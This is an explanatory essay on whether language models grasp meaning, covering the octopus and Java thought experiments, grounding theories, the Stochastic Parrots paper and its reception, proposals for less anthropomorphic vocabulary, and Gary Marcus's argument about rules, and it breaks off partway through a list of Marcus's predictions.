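A more serious difficulty for conceptual role theory is that many different networks of concepts could be equally coherent. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that something outside the network has to explain why ours fits our world. Suppose, for example, a system is told that east is a quarter turn clockwise from north, south from east, west from south, and north from west. These relations would still hold if "north" named the direction that is really east and the other three words shifted with it. The words can be matched to directions in four ways that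 preserve the relations, so the relations alone can't determine which is right. Pointing to the real north once would settle what all four words refer to.

Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, which matters for some concepts and not for others. On this view, the octopus has gaps in its concepts, such as not knowing what a coconut looks like, but still knows other parts of their roles. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) reaches a similar position using the philosopher Gottlob Frege's distinction between a word's reference and its sense. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense, since someone can understand both without knowing that they name the same planet. If meaning includes sense, a model's representations can arguably carry some meaning.

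Both sides agree that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut, but they disagree about whether its word "coconut" therefore has no meaning or only an incomplete one.

### What assertions in text reveal

The premise that training data contain only form is also open to doubt. Code on GitHub includes unit tests, which check that programs work. A test might set `x = 3` and then assert that `x == 3`. Programmers generally expect their assertions to be true, so a model that sees enough of them could learn what the code does.

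Bender and Koller accept that a learner could conceivably learn the meaning of Java in this way, but they argue that it would have partial grounding as well as form, because its developers must have enabled it to recognise and interpret the tests. Developers may not need to do this. A model that predicts the next token has to predict what follows `assert square(7) ==`, and the most general way to get such cases right is to calculate the square.

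Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, examined mathematically how much a learner could get from assertions. They imagine a learner that can ask an oracle whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context. If $[\![e\mid\kappa]\!]$ is the value of expression $e$ when the text around it is $\kappa$, the oracle's answer is

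$$\aleph(e,e'\mid\kappa)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } [\![e\mid\kappa]\!]=[\![e'\mid\kappa]\!]\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

After a finite number of questions, the learner has to give each expression a representation. It succeeds if a second program, which can't consult the oracle, can use these representations to tell whether any two expressions are equal in any context where both are valid.

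Merrill and colleagues prove that this is possible if every expression has the same value wherever it can occur. Simple arithmetic works this way, since 2+6 is always 8. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until the oracle declares one equal to 2+6. That string's position in the order becomes the representation of 2+6. Every other expression with the same value, such as 5+3, leads to the same string and gets the same number. The learner can therefore find out which expressions are equal without anything connecting "8" with eight apples.

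Their second theorem concerns languages in which an expression's value can change with its context. They construct programs containing a function, `leq()`, that returns whether a number $n$ is less than $M$. Each program specifies $n$, but the learner isn't given $M$, which is the same in every program and may be infinite. The learner has to represent `leq()` well enough to determine when it equals `True`.

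Suppose it asks about the programs in which $n$ is 5, 100 and 1,000, and the two expressions are equal each time. If $M$ is infinite, they are always equal. But if $M$ is 1,001, they differ whenever $n$ is at least 1,001. The answers so far fit both possibilities. However large an $n$ it asks about, $M$ could be finite but larger still, so no finite number of questions can establish that $M$ is infinite.

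The theorem supports Bender and Koller less than it first seems to, because it demands perfect answers for numbers of any size. If $n$ is at most a million, the learner can find what it needs to know about $M$ in about 20 questions by repeatedly halving the range. Without a limit, even a learner that could run the programs and see their outputs would fail, since a finite number of runs leaves the same possibilities open. The impossibility therefore comes from the unlimited range of $M$, not from having only text. Merrill and colleagues don't claim to have proved anything about natural languages, but they expect them to be harder than code to learn from assertions.

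### Reference inherited from other speakers

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) object that a model's training data are "not bare strings of symbols", because the words have histories that connect them to things. They draw on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Ostertag's *Language Models and Externalism* (2025) sets out their case and replies to it.

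Mandelkern and Linzen give the example of Luke, who reads a single sentence saying that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete, and then repeats it. The sentence is false and Luke knows nothing else about Peano, but he still refers to Peano, because his use of the name traces back through other people's to the man himself. They also cite the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who imagined a planet just like Earth except that its rivers contain a different chemical, XYZ, that looks and behaves like water. The people there call it "water", and their word refers to XYZ even if nobody on either planet knows any chemistry. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that a model's words may refer in the same way, since those words come from the same community of speakers.

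Ostertag replies that this history isn't enough. In the philosopher Saul Kripke's account of how names pass between people, someone who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that it is an open question whether models have such intentions. Ostertag also argues that a word's history doesn't settle precisely what it refers to. H₂O has always been involved in the history of "water", but so has the oxygen in it, so the history alone can't explain why the word refers to H₂O and not oxygen. Ostertag allows that models might still refer if they have the right intentions, or if Kripke was wrong to require them.

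Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, their argument does little to show that models understand anything, since Luke can refer to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him. If a word's history were enough for it to refer, the word "father" in ELIZA's replies would refer to fathers too, although the program only matched keywords.

### How much of the world is in the text

The strongest objection to the premise that form carries too little information is that text contains a lot of structure. Piantadosi and Hill compare text to a projection of human thought into fewer dimensions, like a shadow. They point out that mathematicians can sometimes reconstruct the shape of a system with many dimensions from a record of only one dimension. Intuition may therefore be a poor guide to what a learner can recover from text.

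Bender (2023) relies on such an intuition in a later thought experiment. In her talk *ChatGP-why*, she asks the audience to imagine being alone in the National Library of Thailand with unlimited time, after someone has removed every document that contains pictures or text in a language other than Thai. The question is whether a visitor who knows no Thai could learn it there. One might look for a Thai translation of a familiar book, but Bender replies that only strategies that bring in outside information will work.

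Research on translation suggests that a visitor could need little outside information. Piantadosi and Hill cite a system that learned to translate by matching the patterns among words in two languages, without being given any pairs of corresponding words. A visitor with enough English text and computing power might match Thai words to English ones in the same way. The English would be outside information, as Bender says, but the visitor wouldn't need any examples of Thai words with their translations.

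Experiments on colour words also suggest that a model can infer many connections from a few. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a study in which GPT-3 saw some colour words paired with RGB codes, the three numbers that specify a colour on a screen. It then produced fairly accurate codes for other colour words. However, RGB codes are themselves text, and many web pages list them next to colour names, which weakens this evidence.

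The premise holds in its strictest form because, as the compass example shows, relations between words can't always determine what the words are about. But Bender and Koller go too far in calling the reconstruction of meaning from form "hopeless". If the patterns in text can determine most of what words mean once a few words are connected to the world, then a text-only learner may be missing much less than the octopus story suggests.

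### From symbol grounding to vector grounding

The question of how words connect to the world is older than language models. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad asked how a computer's symbols could have meaning of their own, without borrowing it from the people who interpret them. He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which every definition leads only to more Chinese words.

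Language models compute with vectors, which are lists of numbers, so Coelho Mollo and Millière call the modern version of the symbol grounding problem the vector grounding problem. They distinguish five things that researchers call "grounding". Four of them connect words, respectively, to sensory or motor representations, to other words, to what another speaker means by them, and to a database. Each connects one representation to another and leaves open what the second one is about. The fifth, referential grounding, connects a representation to the thing it represents, and they argue that only this kind solves the problem.

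Coelho Mollo and Millière summarise their solution in a later post with the same title. They set two conditions for referential grounding:

- An internal state must carry information about something in the world, perhaps through a long chain of causes.
- Evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because carrying that information was useful to the system.

The selection condition explains how a representation can be wrong. Smoke carries information about fire, but it has no function, so it can't misrepresent anything. Evolution selected certain neurons in the brain because they respond to edges in what a person sees. If one fires when there is no edge, it has misrepresented the scene.

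Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models can meet both conditions. People write about the world they live in, so their text carries information about it. This connection is indirect, but so is most people's connection to quarks or ancient cities. Post-training can then provide the selection, because training a model to give accurate answers favors internal states that help it get the facts right. More tentatively, they suggest that predicting text may sometimes be enough. For example, a model trained to predict moves in a board game may learn to track the positions of the pieces because this helps it predict the next move.

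The argument from post-training depends on the quality of the feedback. Raters sometimes prefer false answers, such as the claim that ketchup counts as a smoothie, and training on their choices selects for answers that please them. The argument is stronger where a program checks each answer, but such checks are mostly available for mathematics and code. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the problem is still unsolved.

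A reader's comment below the post objects that a thermometer tracks temperature without understanding it. Coelho Mollo and Millière would not dispute this, since they say that a system can have internal states that represent things without having a mind or understanding language.

### Images, feedback and actions

Bender and Koller's argument covers only systems trained solely to predict strings. They say it doesn't apply to a model that also learns from other data, and that such a model might acquire meaning to the extent that the data reflect communicative intents. Current chatbots have been through post-training, and many also learn from images, so the original argument doesn't directly apply to them.

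Images connect language to something outside it, and Bender and Koller describe training on text together with photos as one approach to grounding. On their definitions, though, photos supply only part of what is missing. A photo captioned "dog" connects the word to an appearance but reveals little about what a speaker might want to achieve by saying it, which a listener must recover to understand the speaker.

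Bender and Koller's evidence about children also suggests that images aren't enough. They cite a report that Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it, although the programmes combined speech with pictures. Toddlers learn the names of objects better when an adult is focusing on the same object. Both findings suggest that interaction matters more than pictures, but they concern how children learn and don't show that a machine must learn the same way.

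Other researchers have looked for a connection between text and images in models trained separately on each. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the vectors language models assign to words can be mapped precisely onto those of models trained on images, and presents this as evidence against the octopus argument. Eichholtz (2023), in *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics*, criticises an earlier proposal of this kind by Anders Søgaard. The reasoning behind the vector grounding problem also suggests that matching the two sets of vectors doesn't explain what makes either set about actual dogs, because the image model's vectors are representations too.

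Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that even complete sensory data wouldn't guarantee grounding. They imagine brain implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do throughout their lives. A model trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings would learn detailed connections between words, sights and movements. It would still only be predicting recordings, as a language model predicts text, though it would have far more information about the world.

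Feedback gives a model information that both the recordings and the octopus lack. Bender and Koller say that the octopus has no way to form and test guesses about what people intend. When raters choose between two replies, their choice is some evidence of which reply better served the person's purpose. The model never sees a coconut, but it learns from the rater's judgment, which is a crude test of intent.

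Some systems also learn from the results of actions. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, that train on images, language and records of the robot's position and movements. Training preserves some of the models' internal states because they help the robot act successfully, which connects those states to objects much more directly than a caption does.

The Java thought experiment depends on withholding every program's output, but this data is easy to supply for programming languages because a coding agent can run a program and see what it does. Bender and Koller define the meaning of a Java program as the function from its inputs to its outputs. A model trained on such results has evidence about both, so by their definition it could learn what Java means.

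## What the stochastic parrots paper claimed

The octopus argument returns briefly in Bender's best-known paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which she wrote with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell for a conference in March 2021. Most of the paper concerns the dangers of making language models ever larger. Models were growing very quickly at the time. Bender and colleagues list BERT, from 2019, with 340 million parameters, and Google's Switch-C, from early 2021, with 1.57 trillion, about 4,600 times as many.

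### Energy and money

Bender and colleagues argue that at this scale researchers should consider the environmental impact first. They cite an estimate that one training procedure for a translation model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. A single training run of BERT took about as much energy as a flight across the United States. In English-to-German translation, a gain of 0.1 points on BLEU, a standard quality score, cost about $150,000 in computing.

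"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also objects that the environmental harm from large language models falls on people who are unlikely to benefit from them. The Maldives may be under water by 2100, and floods in Sudan had just affected 800,000 people, yet nobody was building comparable models for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. The paper recommends that researchers report the energy they use and evaluate models on efficiency as well as performance.

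The most striking of these figures, the 284 tonnes, was wrong. It included an automated search through many network designs, and Google researchers later calculated that the estimate was about 88 times too high, mainly because the real search had used small stand-in models.

The broader concern about energy use has held up better. Bender and colleagues noted that running a model might eventually use more energy than training it, and hundreds of millions of people now use chatbots. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and expected their consumption to roughly double by 2030, mainly because of AI. Data centres do much besides AI, so language models account for a smaller share. Duran (2026), in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, introduces an interview in which Gebru argues that AI data centres do severe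 environmental damage and aren't really necessary.

### The dispute with Google

Gebru and Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team when they worked on the paper. In late 2020, according to Wikipedia's article *Stochastic parrot*, Google asked for the paper to be retracted or for its employees' names to be taken off it. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, wrote that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication". He complained that it ignored newer work on making models more efficient and less biased.

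Gebru set conditions for removing her name and offered to arrange her departure if Google refused them. Google accepted this as an immediate resignation, while Gebru says Google fired her. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential files out of its systems. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's dismissal.

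The byline still reflects the dispute. Mitchell appears as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", with "The Aether" as her institution. Bender's slides for a 2022 talk credit three collaborators the published paper doesn't list.

The error in the carbon figure partly supports Dean's complaint about efficiency. The published version does discuss smaller models and ways to measure energy use, though it may differ from the draft that Dean read. The dispute also made the paper famous before the conference. Bender's collection of press coverage, *Stochastic Parrots*, includes a December 2020 MIT Technology Review article summarising the unpublished draft.

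### What the training data contain

A huge collection of web text can still come from a narrow group of people. GPT-2's developers gathered pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's editors found that only 8.8% to 15% were women or girls. GPT-3's developers then trained a classifier to pick out web pages that resembled GPT-2's data, and this filtering carried the same slant into a much larger collection.

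Filtering can add its own bias to training data. The dataset used to train Switch-C excludes every page containing any of about 400 "dirty" words, most of them related to sex. The filter removes pornography, but Bender and colleagues point out that it also suppresses pages that LGBTQ people wrote for one another.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* predicted that models would pick up the prejudices in their training data and repeat them, and this has happened. *Media*, Bender's list of articles that quote her, includes a 2024 Bloomberg report on tests that found racial bias in OpenAI's GPT as a recruiting tool, and a July 2025 Indian Express article about Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, which had praised Adolf Hitler. The Grok episode is weaker evidence about training data, because post-training and hidden instructions also shape what a chatbot writes. Developers can use these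 later stages to suppress a prejudice or introduce one, and the paper contains little about them.

Bender and colleagues also feared "value-lock", in which models preserve attitudes that society has since left behind. They gave the example of the Black Lives Matter movement, which changed how Wikipedia covered police shootings, including earlier ones. They thought even large companies probably couldn't afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up. That prediction failed, as companies now release new models every few months and connect them to web search.

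To address bad data, Bender and colleagues recommended that developers budget for documentation from the start and collect only as much text as that budget can cover. Most of the industry did the opposite. Olmo 3 is an exception, with an openly documented pretraining collection of 6 trillion tokens. At about four characters per token, that is some forty times the 570 gigabytes the paper lists for GPT-3. Documentation on this scale is possible, although developers can publish a collection without knowing everything in it.

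### Benchmarks and misdirected research

Bender and colleagues found that about 26% of the papers they sampled from three leading conferences since 2018 cited BERT. They worried that researchers were working to beat tests of language understanding without getting closer to understanding itself. Other researchers had shown, by removing accidental cues from test questions, that some models had exploited those cues. Bender and colleagues therefore wanted researchers to study how a model reaches its score. They also recommended "pre-mortems", in which a team, before starting a project, imagines that the project has failed and works backwards to the causes.

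"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" concludes from this evidence and the octopus argument that "no actual language understanding is taking place". The experiments on cues support only the narrower conclusion that a model whose score collapses when a cue is removed didn't have the ability the test was supposed to measure. That result is not evidence about a different model on a different test.

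The paper's warning that high scores can mislead has held up well, but its doubt about whether ever larger models would bring progress has held up worst of all its claims. Large models, with post-training and tools, went on to solve famous open problems in mathematics, and accidental cues can't explain a correct proof of something nobody had proved before. Size wasn't the only cause, and smaller models with carefully chosen data might also have achieved a lot if anyone had spent as much on them.

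### Text that nobody stands behind

Bender and colleagues reproduce an answer from GPT-3 about Dmitry Utkin, the leader of the Russian mercenary company Wagner. The answer is a fluent biography with dates, battalions and a seat in parliament that Utkin never held. They argue that readers are badly prepared for such text because people interpret language, even a stranger's writing, by working out who produced it and what that person meant. Readers do the same with a language model's output, although no person or organisation has taken responsibility for whether it is true.

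In the paper's most concrete example of harm, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew. Bender and colleagues also foresaw automated term papers, fake extremists on recruitment forums and a cycle in which developers train new models on the biased output of old ones.

This part of the paper was the most speculative at the time. In *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), an interview recorded in October 2024, Bender recalls that she and her co-authors felt they were "on thin ice". In 2020, language models mostly worked inside larger systems. A transcription program, for instance, used one to choose between several possible sentences, and the information still came from the speaker.

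The stochastic parrots paper's best forecast was that fluent machine text would mislead people. Judges have since picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a real person in 73% of Turing-test conversations, and chatbots have given lawyers and students citations to works that don't exist. Wikipedia banned AI-generated text from its articles in March 2026, according to a Decrypt headline on Bender's list. Bender and colleagues expected readers to mistake a machine for a person, but most people who consult ChatGPT know it is a machine and trust it anyway. Watermarks, one of the paper's suggested remedies, would not help those users.

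### The passage that defines the phrase

Bender and colleagues argue that a language model's text isn't and couldn't be grounded in communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind, because the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener" and the machine can't share thoughts either. They infer that readers supply the coherence they see in the text. They conclude that a language model is a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data according to probability, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot."

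Some of these claims can be tested by experiment, but the claim about intent is mostly conceptual. If intent means choosing words for their effect on a listener and changing them when they fail, a system that reliably did this would count against the claim, but if intent means wanting something, no transcript could count against it. In a footnote, Bender and colleagues suggest looking at whether the system, or the organisation that runs it, is accountable for the truth of the system's output. This makes intent partly a matter of law, because a statute that held companies liable for every false sentence would satisfy the test without any change to the model.

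Researchers can test the claim about a world model by looking inside a network for states that track some part of the world, altering them and seeing whether the output changes to match. Salvaggio (2026), in a line-by-line reading of the passage, defends the claim by taking "the world" to mean how things currently stand outside the text. By that definition, a chatbot that checks a live railway timetable gains little, since it only receives more text. But a dispatcher in a windowless office receives the same text, and nobody would say that the dispatcher has no idea where the train is. Salvaggio could answer that the dispatcher has seen trains, but that repeats the octopus argument, which has little to do with whether the network contains a model of anything.

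The claim about the reader is also empirical, and Salvaggio finds it the hardest to accept because raters' feedback adjusts the text to suit an imagined reader. For example, a post-trained model asked to explain something to a six-year-old writes simply. This isn't conclusive, since a model could imitate the style of children's books without representing what a child knows. An experiment could test which of these the model is doing by giving readers different beliefs while keeping the style the same.

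The reason Bender and colleagues give for all three claims does not fully support them. As Salvaggio points out, people wrote much of the text on the web to share their thoughts with others. The data don't include the intents behind the words, but a learner may be able to infer them, and post-training adds people's judgments of the model's replies.

Readers supply some of the coherence they find in text, as ELIZA's users did when they confided in a keyword program, but they don't always supply all of it. When a proof checker accepts a model's proof, the coherence is in the proof, because the checker doesn't imagine a mind behind the symbols.

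The phrase "stitching together" sounds like a claim about mechanism. If it means that a model copies long sequences, it is largely false, since even GPT-2 mostly produced new ones. Bender rejects this reading in the 2024 interview, explaining that "stochastic" means the model parrots things back "but not verbatim". If the sequences can be as short as single tokens, then everything written in English is also stitched together from forms that someone has used before.

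### "Just a description"

The phrase "stochastic parrot" soon spread beyond its original definition, and many people now use it as an insult for AI in general. Language Log's *Stochastic popinjay and Perso-Arabic art / adab* recounts that it beat "ChatGPT" to become the American Dialect Society's AI-related word of 2023, a category the society created that year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted that he was a stochastic parrot "and so r u". Wikipedia's article called the phrase a "disparaging metaphor" in a July 2025 copy and a metaphor with "a negative connotation" in March 2026.

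Bender dislikes some uses of the phrase "stochastic parrot". In *Unsafe AI for Education* she says that the verb "to parrot" is a better source for the metaphor than the bird, since real parrots undoubtedly have inner lives of some kind. She thinks that people who identify with AI took the phrase as an insult to the machines and then began using it against each other. She says it is dehumanising when applied to a person but "just a description" of a language model. In a May 2026 essay she called the phrase a description, not an argument or a hypothesis. IEEE Spectrum published an interview with her in June, headlined "Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on 'Stochastic Parrots'".

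Mitchell's March essay, *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot*, narrowed the phrase in another way. The stochastic parrots paper supports her distinction between "AI" and language models, since it applies the phrase only to language models. A coding agent, for example, is more than the language model inside it because it also runs programs and reads the results.

Bender is right that "stochastic parrot" is a label, not an argument, and that anyone who wants to refute the argument also has to address the octopus paper. But her reply is wrong about the surrounding passage, which does make an argument. A few sentences before the definition, the stochastic parrots paper gives a reason for its claim, saying that the text can't have had any grounding "because" of what the training data contained. The definition itself opens with "Contrary to how it may seem", so it is meant to correct a mistaken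 belief about how these systems work, and that correction could itself be wrong.

One common complaint about the "stochastic parrot" description is that it is out of date. According to the July 2025 Wikipedia article, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and several benchmark studies have challenged the metaphor by pointing to reasoning and problem-solving in newer models. The stronger version of the complaint is that reinforcement learning has shifted a reasoning model's probabilities towards correct answers, so the paper's word "haphazardly" is a poor description of how the model produces text.

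The other complaint is that the description can't be proved false. If only an accountable speaker with experiences can refer to meaning, then no performance, however good, would count against it. The two complaints are compatible because they apply to different parts of the sentence. Evidence has overtaken the part about stitching, at least for reasoning models, while the part about meaning depends on a definition and can't be tested. Someone who accepts the definition can still call the strongest current system a stochastic parrot, but can't use the phrase to predict what the system will fail to do.

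Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, argues that some critics use the parrot metaphor to dismiss language models, while others soften their criticism whenever the models improve. In Guest's view, both overlook the more important issue of what kind of work the models do and who is harmed by it. This focus is closer to the 2021 paper than most uses of the phrase "stochastic parrot" are, but it also makes the phrase less relevant to whether a given answer is right.

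### Human words for software

The vocabulary readers use may encourage them to imagine a mind behind the text. Bender has made this her main practical concern. In her encyclopedia article on artificial intelligence, she traces the problem to the field's name, which John McCarthy and his colleagues chose for a grant proposal in the 1950s. She says the name was a marketing term from the start and argues that it still groups unrelated technologies, such as protein-structure prediction and face matching, as if they were one thing.

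Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, argue that human terms hide the limitations of these systems. They object even to critical phrases, such as that a chatbot "makes up" facts. Their follow-up, *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, sorts the offending words by what they attribute to software, such as thought, emotion or agency, and suggests replacements:

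| Usual wording | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|
| image recognition | image labeling |
| chatbots are good at … | chatbots are good for … |
| prompt | text input |
| chatbot | conversation simulator |
| ChatGPT assisted students | the students used ChatGPT |
| hallucination | undesirable output |
| AI agent | probabilistic, unverified software manipulator |

The best of these restore information. "The students used ChatGPT" shows who acted and who might have to answer for it. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) makes the same case for policy documents, where human terms for AI can draw attention away from the companies that build and deploy a system.

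Other replacements lose information. "Undesirable output" covers a racial slur, a dull poem and an invented court case, and only the last is a hallucination in the usual sense. Bender objects to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that the system perceives something, makes light of a symptom of mental illness, and implies that the system is normally right and occasionally slips. In her view, a model only produces likely words, and if they happen to be true, "that's by chance". Bender and Inie also hold that the system makes no fundamental distinction between desirable and undesirable outputs, and that only the people reading them do.

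This claim goes beyond vocabulary, and the evidence is against it. The same process produces true and false sentences, but even in the old models that Steyvers and colleagues tested, the internal probabilities were a fairly useful guide to which answers were right.

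## Rules and abstraction: Gary Marcus's critique

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, shares Bender's low opinion of language models, but his argument is about rules. He holds that networks which learn from examples stay too close to those examples and so miss rules that people pick up easily. This is a claim about what such systems will get wrong, so researchers can test it more directly than most of the octopus argument. Marcus has made this argument since 1998, so many of his predictions can now be checked.

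### Rules that hold for every value

English speakers turn "walk" into "walking", and they can do the same with a verb they have never heard. Marcus's example is "outgorbachev", for what Boris Yeltsin might have done to Mikhail Gorbachev. In *Relations between Variables* (2003), a chapter of his book *The Algebraic Mind* (first published in 2001), he describes this as a rule over a variable. The progressive form is the stem plus "-ing", whatever the stem is. The simplest such rule is copying, or $f(x)=x$.

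Marcus concentrates on rules that give every input a different output, because nobody can follow them by memorizing answers. Asking whether a number is odd, for example, has only two possible answers, and a system can reach them in many ways. To copy a number it has never seen, however, the system must produce a new output.

People seem to extend rules of this kind very early. Marcus and his colleagues played seven-month-old infants two minutes of nonsense syllables in a fixed pattern, such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li". They then played new syllables, some in the same pattern ("wo fe wo") and some in a different one ("wo fe fe"). The infants paid attention longer when the pattern changed, so they had apparently learned something more general than the syllables.

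### The network that couldn't copy odd numbers

Marcus's best-known example is a task of copying four-digit binary numbers. The training examples are 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000, each paired with itself, and the test is 1111. Nearly everyone answers 1111. When Marcus trained a small network only on numbers ending in 0, it generally answered 1110. The network had learned to copy even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, but failed on odd ones.

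The reason lies in back-propagation, the standard algorithm for training neural networks. Marcus's network had an input unit for each digit, a few hidden units in the middle and an output unit for each digit. After each example, the algorithm changes the weight between input unit $i$ and hidden unit $h$ by

$$\Delta w_{hi}=\eta\,\delta_h\,x_i$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\delta_h$ is the share of the error that the algorithm assigns to the hidden unit, and $x_i$ is the input digit. The fourth digit is 0 in every training example, so $x_4=0$, the change is always zero, and the weights leading from the fourth input keep their random starting values.

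The output side has a similar problem. Leaving out a factor that depends on the type of unit, the weight from hidden unit $h$ to the fourth output changes by

$$\Delta v_{4h}=\eta\,(t_4-y_4)\,z_h$$

where $t_4$ is the correct fourth digit, $y_4$ is the network's output for it and $z_h$ is the activity of the hidden unit. Since $t_4$ is always 0, training only ever pushes the fourth output towards 0. The errors on the other three digits don't appear in the formula. The network can become perfect at copying them, and the fourth output learns nothing from it. The outputs do affect one another indirectly, because they share hidden units, but Marcus argues that this isn't enough to carry the rule across.

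Marcus doesn't think the algorithm is making a mistake. In the training data, the probability that the last digit is 1 is zero, and 1110 is consistent with that. His earlier article, *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), makes the same point with ordinary numbers. Given the pairs (2, 2), (4, 4), (6, 6) and (8, 8), people expect 7 to go with 7, but the examples fit equally well with a rule that copies even numbers and subtracts one from odd ones. A learner has to favor some generalizations over others, and these networks generalize differently from people.

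With the right weights, the same network would copy every number perfectly, but back-propagation doesn't find those weights from even numbers alone. A network that represents the whole number with a single unit does learn to copy every number, because it has only one weight to adjust, and a weight of 1 copies everything. But it can learn little else. It could never learn a phone book, for instance, because the numbers follow no rule. Marcus wanted a system that could learn both general rules and arbitrary pairings like those in a phone book.

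### Elman's kittens

Jeff Elman, whose sentence-predicting network was one of Marcus's targets, replied in *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*. He accepted Marcus's finding but thought it was unimportant. He compared an input that never varies during training to a sense that an animal never uses. Kittens that grow up without seeing horizontal stripes don't develop neurons that respond to them, he argued, but this doesn't show that cats can't follow rules.

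Elman was much more interested in whether a network can use a familiar word in a new role. He trained one to predict the next word in 1,000 sentences from a small artificial language. In these sentences, "boy" was never the object of a verb. After 5,000 training trials, the network still gave "boy" little chance of following "the girl talks to". After 10,000, it treated "boy" as an acceptable continuation. The word had appeared in the same contexts as "girl", "Sue" and "Bob", as the one who eats or gives, so the network had come to represent it in much the same way and treated it like them even in a position where it had never occurred.

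Marcus answered that this was generalization within the training space, and that predicting a class of acceptable words isn't a one-to-one rule. He also had an experiment relevant to the kittens. He gave a network an extra input that told it either to copy a number or to invert it, turning 1110 into 0001. The network practised inverting all sixteen numbers but copying only the even ones. Every unit had been on and off many times, yet the network still couldn't copy 1111, so unfamiliar inputs can't be the whole explanation. What it had learned about the last digit from inverting didn't help it copy.

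Marcus had the stronger argument about those networks. Elman's result matters more for later systems, because it shows how much a system can do by similarity alone with enough text.

### Do language models have the same problem?

The proof doesn't apply to transformers. A transformer uses the same weights at every position in a text, so what it learns about a 1 in the first position more or less applies in the fourth. Attention also lets it copy a token from earlier in the context. Marcus found that Elman's network, after training on "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", couldn't complete "a blicket is a". The network had a separate unit for each word, and it had never been trained to activate the one for "blicket" after that phrase. A language model splits a word like "blicket" into pieces that it has produced millions of times.

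Marcus listed what a system would need to do to follow rules freely: distinguish variables from their values, represent relations between variables, assign a value to a variable, apply an operation to any value, and learn such relations from examples. He never said that neural networks couldn't meet these requirements, and he had already suggested in the 1998 article that an architecture that did might avoid the problem. But he would say that such a network implemented rules. This is reasonable, but it makes his general position harder to test than his specific predictions, because a network's failure confirms it and a network's success can also be counted as symbol manipulation.

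In *"Math is hard" — if you are an LLM*, Marcus (2023) discusses MathGLM, a model with 2 billion parameters trained on 50 million arithmetic records. It got 85% of five-digit multiplications right, compared with 5% for ChatGPT and 100% for a pocket calculator. Its accuracy fell as the numbers grew and similar examples became rarer in its training data. Marcus concluded that MathGLM had never learned the procedure for multiplication, and he saw this as the same failure he had identified before. He wrote that language models "on their own remain stuck", though he thought a hybrid might work.

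The declining scores are good evidence that MathGLM relied on similarity, but weaker evidence about language models in general. Most people know how to do long multiplication but can't multiply five-digit numbers in their heads, and they too make more mistakes as the numbers get longer. A reasoning model can write out the long multiplication, and one with tools can run a program.

Another result from that year fits his argument better. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, showed that a model trained on "Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany" won't automatically be able to say who the ninth Chancellor was. Marcus had described nearly the same failure in 2001. Anyone who learns that Dweezil is Moon's sibling knows that Moon is Dweezil's, but a network of Geoffrey Hinton's that learned family relations had no way to infer this about new people. Marcus took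 the 2023 finding as proof that the error had lasted for decades. But models can usually reverse a statement in the prompt, so the problem is in how training stores facts, not in an inability to see that the relation works both ways.

### The link to hallucination

Marcus also says that he foresaw hallucination in 2001. In *The Algebraic Mind*, he argues that networks which represent a person as a bundle of features have trouble keeping individuals apart, so a fact about one person tends to spread to similar people. His favourite modern example is a chatbot's claim that he owned a pet chicken named Henrietta. In *Why DO large language models hallucinate?*, he guesses that the error arose because a different Gary had illustrated a book with Henrietta in the title. Google's AI summary also called his friend Harry Shearer, an American, a "British actor", perhaps because so many entertainers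 are British.

In *Humans versus Machines*, Marcus says more generally that the process that lets a model generalize also makes it hallucinate. His 2001 argument predicts such mistakes. It explains less well why a model would state a doubtful guess confidently when it could abstain, which has more to do with how models are trained and scored.

### The wall

Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, was already a huge success when Marcus published *Deep Learning, A critical appraisal* (2018). He wrote that it "may well be approaching a wall" and listed ten limits:

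1. It needs a great deal of data.
2. What it learns is shallow and transfers poorly to new situations.
3. It has no natural way to handle hierarchical structure, such as clauses within clauses.
4. It struggles with open-ended inference.
5. Its workings aren't transparent enough.
6. It makes little use of prior knowledge.
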